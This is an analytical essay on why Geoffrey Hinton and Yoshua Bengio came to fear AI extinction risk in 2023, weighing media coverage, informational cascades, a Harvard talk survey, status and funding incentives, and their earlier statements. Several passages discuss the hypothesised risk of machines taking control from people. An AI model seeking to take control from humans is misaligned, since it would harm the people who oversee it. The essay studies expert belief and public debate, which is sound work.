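Headlines can nevertheless change what people believe about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk from AI, and a control group read none. In the two experiments that measured it, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These shifts were small, and participants answered the questionnaire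 within minutes of reading the headlines. The participants were also members of the public. Experts with their own evidence would probably be swayed less, though reading such headlines every day for months might have a larger effect.

The press also selects whom to quote and sharpens what they say. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. When coverage is that concentrated, two famous researchers can change it by changing their minds, even if nobody else in the field does.

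The BBC's "lost" headline of 31 May, which Bengio disputes, is a good example of sharpening. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, reported the interview for Fortune the same morning. Her quotation includes his remark about the emotional challenge, but not what he recalls saying about career and identity, and continues, "You could say I feel lost." Perhaps he did say this and objects only to the headline's words "over his life's work", which would change its meaning, but only a recording could settle that.

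Other outlets then made the story still more dramatic. Landymore's headline, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, is stronger than anything in Bengio's own account. Landymore reports him as saying that he would have put safety before usefulness had he known how fast AI would develop, which makes some regret a fair inference but doesn't justify "wracked". Pringle's article also begins by describing all three Turing laureates as warning the industry to slow down, although she later reports that LeCun rejected any such delay. Someone who read only the headlines and first paragraphs would have thought the field's leaders were more anguished and more united than they were.

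This matters for explaining the turns only if researchers formed their views of one another from the newspapers. Hinton and Bengio were friends and didn't need to rely on them. A younger researcher with no such access might easily have concluded that everyone important was now terrified. The worst headlines came too late to have started Hinton's or Bengio's turn. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of the year's coverage, describes a "headline competition" that peaked with Time's cover of 12 June, "THE END OF HUMANITY", after both men had signed the extinction statement.

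### Ghost stories

*The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023) reposts an article that Will Douglas Heaven wrote for MIT Technology Review in June 2023. A meme here is an idea that spreads because people enjoy or feel compelled to pass it on, whether or not it is true. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious". François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said that existential risk "has always been a good story".

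Whittaker's claim about evidence is too strong. It may be true of the argument that a much more intelligent machine would be hard to control, which has changed little, but not of whether anybody could build such a machine soon. As for Chollet's remark, if the story was always good, its appeal can't by itself explain why experts who had resisted it for years believed it in 2023. Whittaker and Chollet both suggested what had changed. Whittaker thought that talking to a chatbot made it seem plausible that AI was human-like, and that people then extrapolated without evidence. Chollet said that people saw a sudden jump in capabilities "as a harbinger of more future jumps", which is very close to the rational explanation.

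Peers can also spread reassurance. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, told an audience that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the joke in interviews for years. Bengio writes that he used to believe the arguments AI researchers commonly gave for dismissing the risk, and that these arguments were still common in August 2023. If we attribute his alarm to the influence of his peers, we should explain his earlier calm in the same way.

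The years around 2015 also test how much media attention can do by itself. News coverage of AI grew greatly from about 2014 to 2016, in some studies by orders of magnitude, and Heaven recalls that Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk were publicly warning of existential risk as deep learning began to succeed. Hinton and Bengio could hardly have missed this, yet neither turned to AI risk then. Publicity for the idea was therefore not enough while AI systems were weak. The comparison is imperfect because most coverage then was favourable to AI and the famous people giving warnings weren't AI researchers. Similar messages can also reach audiences of very different sizes. Fortune (2026) describes two nearly identical resignation warnings, one of which drew 6.1 million views in 2024 and the other more than 100 million in 2026.

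### Following the first speakers

A warning from a respected colleague is harder to ignore than one from Hawking or Musk, who were not Hinton's peers. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how deferring to others can lead a whole group to the same mistake, even if everyone in it reasons well.

Suppose AI is either dangerous or safe, and the two start out equally likely. Each researcher has one private piece of evidence, or signal, that is correct two times in three. They announce their verdicts one after another. Each hears the earlier verdicts but can't see the signals behind them, and each wants only to be right.

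Ann speaks first and follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her verdict. If his signal points the same way, he agrees with her. If it points the other way, the two cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own.

Suppose Ann and Bob both say "dangerous", but the third researcher, Carol, has a signal that points to "safe". A signal pointing to danger is twice as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Ann's and Bob's signals therefore make the odds of danger 4 to 1, and Carol's halves them to 2 to 1. Danger is still more likely, with a probability of two-thirds, so Carol says "dangerous" despite her own signal. Dan, who speaks fourth, learns nothing from her answer, because she would have given it whatever her signal was. He is in the same position as Carol and also says "dangerous", as does everyone after him. A hundred people may agree on the basis of only two signals. This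 is an informational cascade, in which people follow earlier speakers and their own evidence no longer affects what they say.

The result doesn't depend on how Bob breaks a tie. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which he tosses a coin when his signal conflicts with Ann's verdict. This makes his agreement with her weaker evidence. Carol's odds are then only 5 to 4, but she still follows Ann and Bob.

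Cascades are often right, but less often than groups that pool their signals. In the version without the coin, Ann and Bob are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the process starts again with Carol. The group therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five, whereas a hundred people who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong.

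According to the 2021 review, a group can avoid a cascade if people see one another's evidence as well as their verdicts. Each new person then adds information, and the group eventually reaches the truth. A small amount of new public information can also overturn an existing cascade, because cascades rest on so little evidence.

A cascade among AI researchers would require the later speakers to have known what the earlier ones thought, and to have given it more weight than their own evidence. Hinton and Bengio went public so close together that the dates can't establish that either was following the other. Hinton is usually said to have been first, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Bengio "followed" him in airing his anxiety publicly. But Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March, more than a month before Hinton's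 departure from Google became public, and his concern had been growing since the winter. Hinton had also spoken publicly before May. The news items that the Existential Risk Observatory tested in April included a Fox News article in which an AI "godfather" said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

Bengio and Hinton also had plenty of earlier speakers to follow. Russell, a leading AI researcher, had published his warning in 2019, and Bengio read it without changing course. If Bengio tended to accept a respected colleague's verdict over his own evidence, it is odd that he didn't do so then. In the model's terms, he and Hinton look more like Ann and Bob than like Carol.

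Hinton's influence on Bengio is easier to see later in the spring. The Cambridge talk that Bengio credits came at least a month after he signed the pause letter, so it can't explain the signature, but it may help explain why loss of control worried him much more in July than in April. However, Hinton gave him an argument whose steps he could check, and in the model, cascades arise only when people hear verdicts without the evidence. Hinton's standing may still have helped persuade him. Bengio's conclusion that superhuman AI would follow "automatically" went beyond the argument, and he might have noticed the gap if a stranger had made the same argument.

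The model fits the later signatories better. By the end of March, anybody thinking of signing the pause letter could see a long list of names, including Bengio's, but few of their reasons. The model fits the extinction statement less clearly, because the Center for AI Safety collected the signatures before publishing them together. Its first signatories had no published list to read, though the organisers may well have told them who else had agreed. Some of these people no doubt had evidence of their own. Where they didn't use it, their signatures add less to the case for believing the warnings than their number suggests.

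### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a rare before-and-after measurement of how hearing the case for alarm affects people. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superhuman AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised objections for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

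About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both completed surveys for 89 of them. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The change depended heavily on how much they already knew about the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, 60 per cent moved up and none moved down. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent moved up. Of the ten who described their familiarity as expert level, none moved up and two moved down.

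The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. It could equally mean that a skilled speaker had impressed them, since persuasion also makes people more confident.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these results. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long campaigned on this danger, and he was measuring the effect of his own talk. The audience chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate was already 50 per cent before he spoke. There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. There were also only ten experts. If they had the same 22 per cent chance of raising their estimates as the well-read group, there would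 still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of them did. The experts clearly behaved differently from the newcomers, but we can't say that they differed from people who had merely read a lot.

Still, no new AI system appeared during that hour, and nearly a third of the respondents raised their estimates. A talk can evidently change people's estimates without any new evidence about what machines can do. But this doesn't separate social influence from reasoning, because an argument gives people a good reason to change their minds only the first time they hear it.

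The categories also don't fit AI researchers well. "Expert level" referred to familiarity with the arguments about existential risk, which an expert on neural networks may not have. Bengio had reviewed Russell's book, so he would presumably have been among the well-read, whom the event moved least. Hinton, by his own account, had largely ignored the subject, so he may have been closer to a newcomer and therefore more open to arguments that had been in print for years.

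### What attention leads people to examine

Salience can also lead people to examine evidence that was already available. Suppose a man asks a doctor to examine a mole because a colleague has just told him she has skin cancer. Her illness explains why he went to the doctor this month instead of last year, but it isn't evidence about his mole, and what he believes afterwards depends on the biopsy.

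The excitement over ChatGPT could have played the same role for Hinton and Bengio as the colleague. That would explain why Hinton put his two reasons together when he did, but not why the combination alarmed him. When Bengio turned to the AI safety literature, he found that the problem of control was unsolved, as it had been in 2019. His worry explains why he looked, and what he found gave him a reason to stay worried.

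A researcher who became more worried because everybody was talking about ChatGPT was not necessarily making a mistake. The public's enthusiasm was a reason to expect more investment in AI, and more investment was a reason to expect faster progress. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in generative AI, and that this raised concern about existential risk from faster development.

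But attention can also bias what people examine. The man with the mole gets a fair answer because the biopsy doesn't depend on why he came. A worried researcher who turns to the literature on AI safety, however, will find more arguments for worry than against, because much of it is written by people who already think AI dangerous. He could just as well have read about the many failed predictions of human-level AI. Bengio did look for ChatGPT's failures first, and he later wrote answers to a long list of objections, which suggests that his search wasn't entirely one-sided. But he wrote those answers after he had changed his mind, when he had a position to defend.

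Ng's case suggests that attention doesn't determine what a person concludes. By June 2023 he sounded less sure of his Mars comparison. He told Heaven that he was keeping an open mind and speaking with a few people to learn more, and that rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks. He expected AI to cause "massive problems", but he still struggled to see how it could lead to human extinction.

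## The case from status and professional incentives

In 2023 several critics argued that the people warning about extinction stood to gain status, friendlier regulation or money for their field by doing so.

### What the critics said

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, set out a full version of this case in an Undark essay on the extinction statement. He knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends, and thought most were sincere. But he was almost certain that social and commercial forces had also helped motivate the statement.

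Calo thought that companies could deal with far-off dangers cheaply. They would have to commit staff and money to reduce the bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use that AI already causes, but he predicted that they would respond to the risk of extinction with vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories willing to use the right terms. He also argued that "Doomsaying is great marketing," because if AI could end humanity it must be powerful, so businesses will worry about doing without it and governments will worry about losing to China. He concluded that talk of extinction raises the status of the people closest to AI and suggests the easier rules they would like. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement a bluff by people who were in effect shouting "hold me back!", though he told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

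Other critics asked why the public had listened to Hinton in particular. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, organised employees against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones when she worked at Google. She left in 2019; she says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview from the week Hinton's resignation became public, she called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said that she had not seen him at the rallies, that he had not spoken up when Google began to retaliate, and that he was now enjoying the approval that came with repenting without having shared the risk.

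Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had a similar complaint. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the prejudices they absorb from their training data. Google told its employees to take their names off it. Gebru asked for changes to the company's review process and said she would consider resigning if she didn't get them. Her employment ended on 2 December. Google maintains that she resigned, and she says that Google fired her. Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest petition, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google fired another critic, Margaret Mitchell, in 2021, as The Daily Dot recalled when Hinton left.

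In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Gebru says that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when she lost her job. Hinton replied that he had never dealt with her at Google and had decided not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case.

Whittaker pointed out that the earliest and most concrete warnings about AI had generally come from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that people seemed to find these warnings easy to ignore until they came "from the father". She may well be right, but Hinton's high status explains why people listened to him, not why he became worried. Status would explain his turn only if he had warned people in order to gain it. The warnings were also received differently partly because their content differed. Gebru's paper was about harms that language models were already causing or soon would,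 while Hinton was chiefly worried about machines taking over, and he told CNN that her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his.

That remark prompted Whittaker to suggest another motive. She imagined a rich man who is not threatened by discrimination or insecure work, but who fears a superintelligent machine because "men like me would not be the most powerful entities in the world". Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who seldom suffer from inequality look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems. Hinton gave this view some support when he told the magazine that digital intelligence might replace humans "as the apex intelligence", a prospect that may be especially frightening to someone who has spent his life among the cleverest people in his field.

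But LeCun is also wealthy and eminent, and so was Hinton around 2016, when he thought there was no need to worry for a long time. Some scientists may rank AI takeover above discrimination partly because a takeover would threaten their own standing, but that can't explain why Hinton changed his mind and LeCun didn't.

### Which incentives could have moved whom

The critics tend to run several incentives together, although each would have affected different people.

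Calo argues that the whole field looks more important if AI might end the world. But that shared benefit gives an individual researcher little reason to warn of the danger. LeCun benefits without signing anything, while a colleague who signs risks looking foolish. Personal credit for giving the warning is a more plausible motive, and it should matter most to people who don't already have much standing.

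*Doom, Inc* (Brownell 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business publication The Logic, gives an example of such an inducement. In late May 2023 Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, to ask him to sign the extinction statement. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic). Tegmark may have meant the names as evidence that serious people agreed with the statement, but signing would also have put Brena in distinguished company. Brena thought about it and declined. He had signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and personal data, and he felt that "something was off" about the new statement. The prospect of such company might well have attracted someone else, though it could hardly have attracted Hinton or Bengio.

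The argument about regulation has two versions that are hard to combine. Calo expected talk of extinction to bring easier rules, but Amir Hajian, a vice-president at the Toronto company Arteria AI, told Brownell that it could bring expensive ones, which would work as a "moat" around the largest companies. If every developer had to pay $10 million for a safety audit, for example, that would be 1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but all of a $10 million one.

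Either version could apply to the executives who signed the extinction statement. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed it while warning the European Union that his company would leave if EU rules became too burdensome. Both versions are much harder to apply to Hinton and Bengio, because of what the two men asked for. Bengio signed a letter calling for a pause that would have stopped OpenAI from training its next large model. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for Elon Musk, who also signed, because a pause might have helped OpenAI's rivals catch up and he announced his own AI company that July. In October 2023, Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*.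 That is far more than the pittance Calo predicted. It also wouldn't do much to protect large companies from smaller competitors, because it would take the same share of every budget.

Companies could ignore the proposal and still benefit from the publicity, so the warnings may have helped them in the way Calo feared. But a warning can help a company even if that was not why the person gave it, and Calo thought most of the signatories were sincere.

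Leaving a company makes it easier to voice concerns, as Hinton, who had left Google, told CNN. This explanation doesn't apply to Bengio, who left no job, or to the executives, who kept theirs. Google's treatment of Gebru suggests that employees who spoke out could face consequences, although Hinton was much more senior and probably had less to fear. Whittaker replied that leaving may be easier but is less effective, since employees who stay can collectively refuse to do the work. Being freer to speak helps explain what someone says publicly, but he may have believed it for years or only for weeks.

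Funding could matter most to people at the start of a career. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that junior academics had "probably" responded to the abundant money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Cho was giving an impression and had not measured the effect. It is hard to infer a motive from a grant, as Brownell's clearest example of a recipient shows. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié received $87,000 and $17,000 in 2022 from a fund linked to the movement, and the money helped him to start an organisation that works on AI policy in Canada. But books he began reading in 2015 had already convinced him of the danger.

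### What Hinton had to gain and lose

Hinton had few professional ambitions left in 2023. He was 75 and had won the Turing Award, and Google had bought his company for $44 million in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). He gave his age as one reason for resigning. Careerism is therefore an unlikely explanation for his turn to AI risk, but his resignation is also weak evidence of courage, because he gave up much less than Gebru and Whittaker did in the middle of their careers. If personal sacrifice is a sign of sincerity, there is stronger evidence that they were sincere.

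Whittaker's talk of redemption fits a man of Hinton's age better, since he might care how people will remember him. However, people only want redemption if they think they have done harm. If Hinton wanted it, he presumably already believed that his work was dangerous, so the wish would explain why he gave interviews but not why he held that belief.

His behaviour doesn't fit well with the more cynical explanation that he exaggerated the danger in order to be admired for confessing. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, which is an unflattering admission. He didn't present himself as a whistleblower either, and kept saying that Google had done nothing wrong. He also wasn't promoting a policy of his own. Brown reports that he told a conference that week he wished he had a simple solution to push,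 but had none.

Hinton may also have found satisfaction in concluding that neural networks had become dangerously intelligent, because it meant his critics were wrong. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) points out that he and Bengio had spent many years battling critics who doubted that a computer could ever imitate the abilities of the human mind. This satisfaction may have made Hinton too ready to believe that a chatbot understood his jokes. But he could also have proclaimed his critics wrong while predicting a golden age, so pride in neural networks doesn't explain why he became afraid of them.

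The public rewards came afterwards. On 2 May 2023 Hinton was on the front page of The New York Times, and he became far better known outside his field than the Turing Award had made him. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks that both men had begun in the 1980s. The prize gave his warnings more weight with the public, but the committee awarded it for his research, 17 months after he resigned. In the spring of 2023, a computer scientist would have had little reason to plan on winning a physics prize.

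A liking for publicity would not explain why Hinton warned about AI risk when he resigned. He probably expected press coverage, but he could have had it earlier, and on many other subjects.

### What Bengio had to gain and lose

Bengio was 59 and still running a large institute, so he could gain or lose more professionally than Hinton could. He was already one of the most cited scientists in the world and was known for taking the social effects of AI seriously, so he didn't need to predict catastrophe to get a hearing from governments. By his own account, his work on these effects included contributing to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–2018, leading a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI from 2020 to 2022, and working with UNESCO on AI governance.

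These positions could also have contributed to Bengio's decision to speak, since a scientist known for his sense of responsibility may find it hard to keep quiet about a danger he believes in. But again, they would not explain why he came to believe in the danger.

He stood to lose the purpose of his research. If human-level AI would be dangerous, then succeeding in his long effort to give neural networks deliberate reasoning would be dangerous too. He would have to doubt the value of his best ideas just when he thought they might work.

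Bengio also lost some goodwill among his peers. Brownell reports that he asked Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, to sign the pause letter. Sutton refused. He had read books by several leading writers on existential risk, including Tegmark, and found none of their arguments convincing. He told Brownell that Bengio and Hinton had "gone to the side of fear" and that he was extremely disappointed in them.

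Bengio gained his new prominence gradually. He signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023. In June he and Tegmark argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI research poses an existential threat. In July he testified to the US Senate. In early November, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, a Canadian minister cited his recent appointment to chair an international study of advanced AI. The British government did not announce the summit until June, so Bengio can't have signed the pause letter hoping for this appointment. He might have begun to expect a similar one by the summer, when his concern about loss of control was growing, but the critics who mention his new influence offer no evidence that he did.

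Rewards can make a change of mind harder to reverse even when they come after it. Once Bengio had agreed to lead a study of the risks, he had a professional reason to keep treating them as serious. If governments and campaigners look for famous scientists who are worried and promote them, the public will also see many worried scientists in important roles, even if none of them became worried to get those roles.

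Some critics suspect a more direct link with money. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bengio told Brownell that he was not affiliated with either organisation and was not an effective altruist. The institute said it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Hinton did not respond to her.

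Brownell suggests a possible intellectual link as well, because Open Philanthropy also funds the research centre of Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio had read. She writes that Bengio described the book as a turning point in his awareness of the risk. This overstates the book's effect, since by his own account he read it without changing course. If the grantmaker influenced Bengio in this way, it did so by supporting someone whose argument he found sound, and he took about four years to act on that argument.

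### Grants, forums and careers

A network of donors and organisations can spread an idea without paying any particular person to believe it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how people who work on AI safety recruit members and produce knowledge. It describes them as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of deciding what is true. The Ahmed study covers the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of future AI, research papers and prize competitions.

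One account begins with an imaginary student who is interested in the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that surpass people, and finds forums about how to do the most good. After graduating, the student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. None of these steps is sinister, but by the end the student's job, reading and friends all belong to one network.

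The activities that Ahmed and colleagues describe can reinforce one another. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon makes safety research look urgent. Donors respond by paying for research and career advice, and some of the people this funding attracts go on to write more forecasts. A community could grow this way around a true belief as easily as a false one, so we can't infer from this growth whether the forecasts are right. But many of the people who share a forecast may not have reached it independently.

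Ahmed gave further examples in a podcast interview, transcribed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching and do research. According to Ahmed, they saw this as just another grant and didn't ask what ideas lay behind it. A professor who accepts such a grant with no strong opinion about extinction may spend the semester reading arguments for worrying about it and come to accept them. Ahmed also said that she and her colleagues had seen people on forums advise one another not to mention a project's links with effective altruism, which would make this influence harder for outsiders to notice.

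Open Philanthropy ran a prize competition, the AI Worldviews Contest, in the same months that leading researchers turned to AI risk. It opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays that might change its views on how soon transformative AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries and that the organisation wanted challenges to its own worldview, so it was not simply buying agreement. But a contest like this can spread concern even if the judges are perfectly fair, because the prize money gives people a reason to spend weeks thinking about AI catastrophe.

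This does not explain well how Hinton and Bengio first became concerned. They had made their careers elsewhere, and neither needed a grant or a forum to be heard. But the network was very useful to them once they were worried. The Future of Life Institute had a letter ready for Bengio to sign, and the Center for AI Safety provided the one-sentence statement that both men signed two months later. Bengio could also read what others had already written about controlling AI. Without these organisations, the two men would probably still have been worried, but they might not have had several hundred co-signatories.

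The timing also counts against money as the original cause, since the winter of 2022–23 was a bad time to take up AI risk for the sake of funding. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Future Fund closed. Open Philanthropy ran a successor to the Future Fund's prize competition but described its own prizes as "much smaller". Ahmed told Hendrix that in 2022 she had asked her coauthors why their study would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year.

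Funding recovered later, from other sources. Governments overtook philanthropists as funders of AI safety around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, and people founded a record 24 safety organisations in 2024. The warnings probably caused some of this growth. The growth may have drawn younger researchers into the field, but it can't have caused the turns to AI risk that came before it.

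Ahmed and colleagues were trying to describe a community, so we can't use their study to estimate how many minds that community changed. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere because reviewers objected to their criticism of the field. If those reviewers were merely defensive, having contributors review one another was a good remedy, but it may also have kept out some useful objections.

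Still, a community that supplies its own funding, arguments and readers needs outsiders to check its work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The study was a pilot, and one person judged all the papers, which covered technical methods rather than the chance of extinction. Independent checks are also scarce in mainstream AI research. But a newcomer such as Bengio, who relied on this literature for his view that nobody knew how to control an AI agent, could not assume that anyone outside the field had tested it.

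### The incentive to dismiss the risk

Before 2023, Bengio had incentives to dismiss the danger. An AI researcher who takes extinction seriously must consider that he may have spent his life contributing to it, which Bengio found painful. Bengio thinks that wanting to think well of his work made reassuring arguments attractive. If he is right, motivated reasoning, or accepting a conclusion because one wants it to be true, helped keep him calm for years.

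This makes Bengio's change of mind somewhat more credible. Courts sometimes admit hearsay they would otherwise exclude if the speaker was saying something against his own interest, on the theory that people don't usually damage themselves with claims they think are false. Bengio's admission that his research might be harmful is similarly good evidence that he means what he says, though he could still be wrong about how dangerous AI is.

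Once he had changed his mind, the same motive could have discouraged him from changing it back. Before 2023 he could feel useful by making AI more capable, and afterwards by warning people and trying to make it safe. If he now concluded that the risk was tiny, he would have to accept that he had frightened the public and abandoned a promising line of research for nothing, which might be as painful as his first change of mind. The wish for a good self-image therefore explains why he was slow to become worried, and may help to explain why he has stayed worried. It doesn't explain why he became worried, because he had to overcome that wish to do so.

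LeCun has a life's work to protect, but so did Hinton and Bengio, and they changed their minds anyway. Anyone can accuse an opponent of finding his own conclusion comforting, and the accusation is often true even when the opponent is right.

Researchers who worried about extinction before 2023 also risked their standing among their colleagues. Many of them had built their own intellectual community outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes, and a professor who joined them could not expect much credit from academic colleagues. Hinton and Bengio were eminent enough to take that risk, and doing so reduced it for everybody else. L'Allié, who had been worried for eight years by then, told Brownell that it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy" and that the letters signed by famous scientists had changed the conversation.

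## Whether beliefs changed or only what was said in public

Most of the evidence that Hinton and Bengio changed their minds comes from what they said about themselves in 2023. People often misremember what they used to think, and someone who has just announced a change of mind may exaggerate it. But both men had been talking about the future of AI for years, so we can compare their recollections with their earlier statements.

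### What Hinton said in 2015

Hinton told Lazarus in May 2023 that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". The version of the interview in The Spectator's world edition, *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, adds that his earlier qualms were about how people would use AI, for example in autonomous weapons. In a later New Yorker interview, *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

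The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian had heard Hinton express a much darker view in 2015, while writing *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom for The New Yorker. Khatchadourian went with Bostrom to a conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton gave the keynote. At the end, Hinton told Bostrom that AI would not arrive before 2070 and placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless".

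It isn't clear what Hinton thought was hopeless. He was probably echoing Bostrom, who had complained earlier that day that some people considered controlling AI hopeless and others considered it easy, so neither group saw any reason to work on it. But when Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

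Khatchadourian then asked Hinton directly whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby could control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". Almost eight years later, he gave Lazarus the same argument, with the same exception. He also used the word "hopeless" again after his turn. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* quotes him as saying that if machines want control, our keeping it "will be hopeless".

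Hinton had therefore ignored the threat only by doing nothing about it. He already believed that people would probably be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves, the part of the argument that many of his colleagues rejected. He changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive. In 2015 he put them at least 55 years away, when he would have been well over 100. In May 2023 he told Lazarus "maybe twenty years, maybe five".

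Hinton's timeline may have shortened in two steps. In a CBS interview in March 2023, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. Most of the 20-to-50-year range falls before 2070, so he had apparently become less sceptical between 2015 and his final change of mind. We shouldn't put much weight on the difference between a remark at a conference and a recollection on television. But if the difference is real, Hinton made some of the earlier, smaller adjustment we would expect from someone following the evidence.

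Hinton also spoke about extinction before he left Google, in the CBS interview. Asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and declined to go further. Five weeks later he told Lazarus there was "a significant chance". He also told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself to some extent, so he may have believed in March what he said in May. That would explain a few weeks of caution but not the years before, since he was already working for Google when he gave Khatchadourian his gloomy opinion.

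### What Bengio said before 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Bengio and LeCun both signed it. Since a researcher could support such work without fearing extinction, we can infer from Bengio's signature only that he was not hostile to the subject.

A year later Bengio was publicly playing down the danger. When Knight, an editor at MIT Technology Review, asked him whether we should worry about how quickly AI was advancing, he said that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress". Malik (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, recommended the interview as "much needed sanity" after the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and summed up its answer as "not anytime soon".

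Readers worried about AI noticed the limits of that reassurance. On the forum LessWrong, the post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* grouped Bengio with Ng and LeCun as public sceptics about imminent extinction. One contributor replied that the three were sceptical in different ways, since Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people thinking about its risks. Another pointed out that Bengio had argued only against imminent danger, and that extinction would still matter if it came later.

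In one reply, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory wrote that he had talked to Bengio about the issue several times and that "he has moved on this issue". The student apparently meant that Bengio had become more concerned, because he also hoped that such progress would continue. About six years later, David Krueger answered a follow-up question addressed to the comment's author, so he seems to have been the student. By then he thought that GPT-3 had "helped change people's views somewhat".

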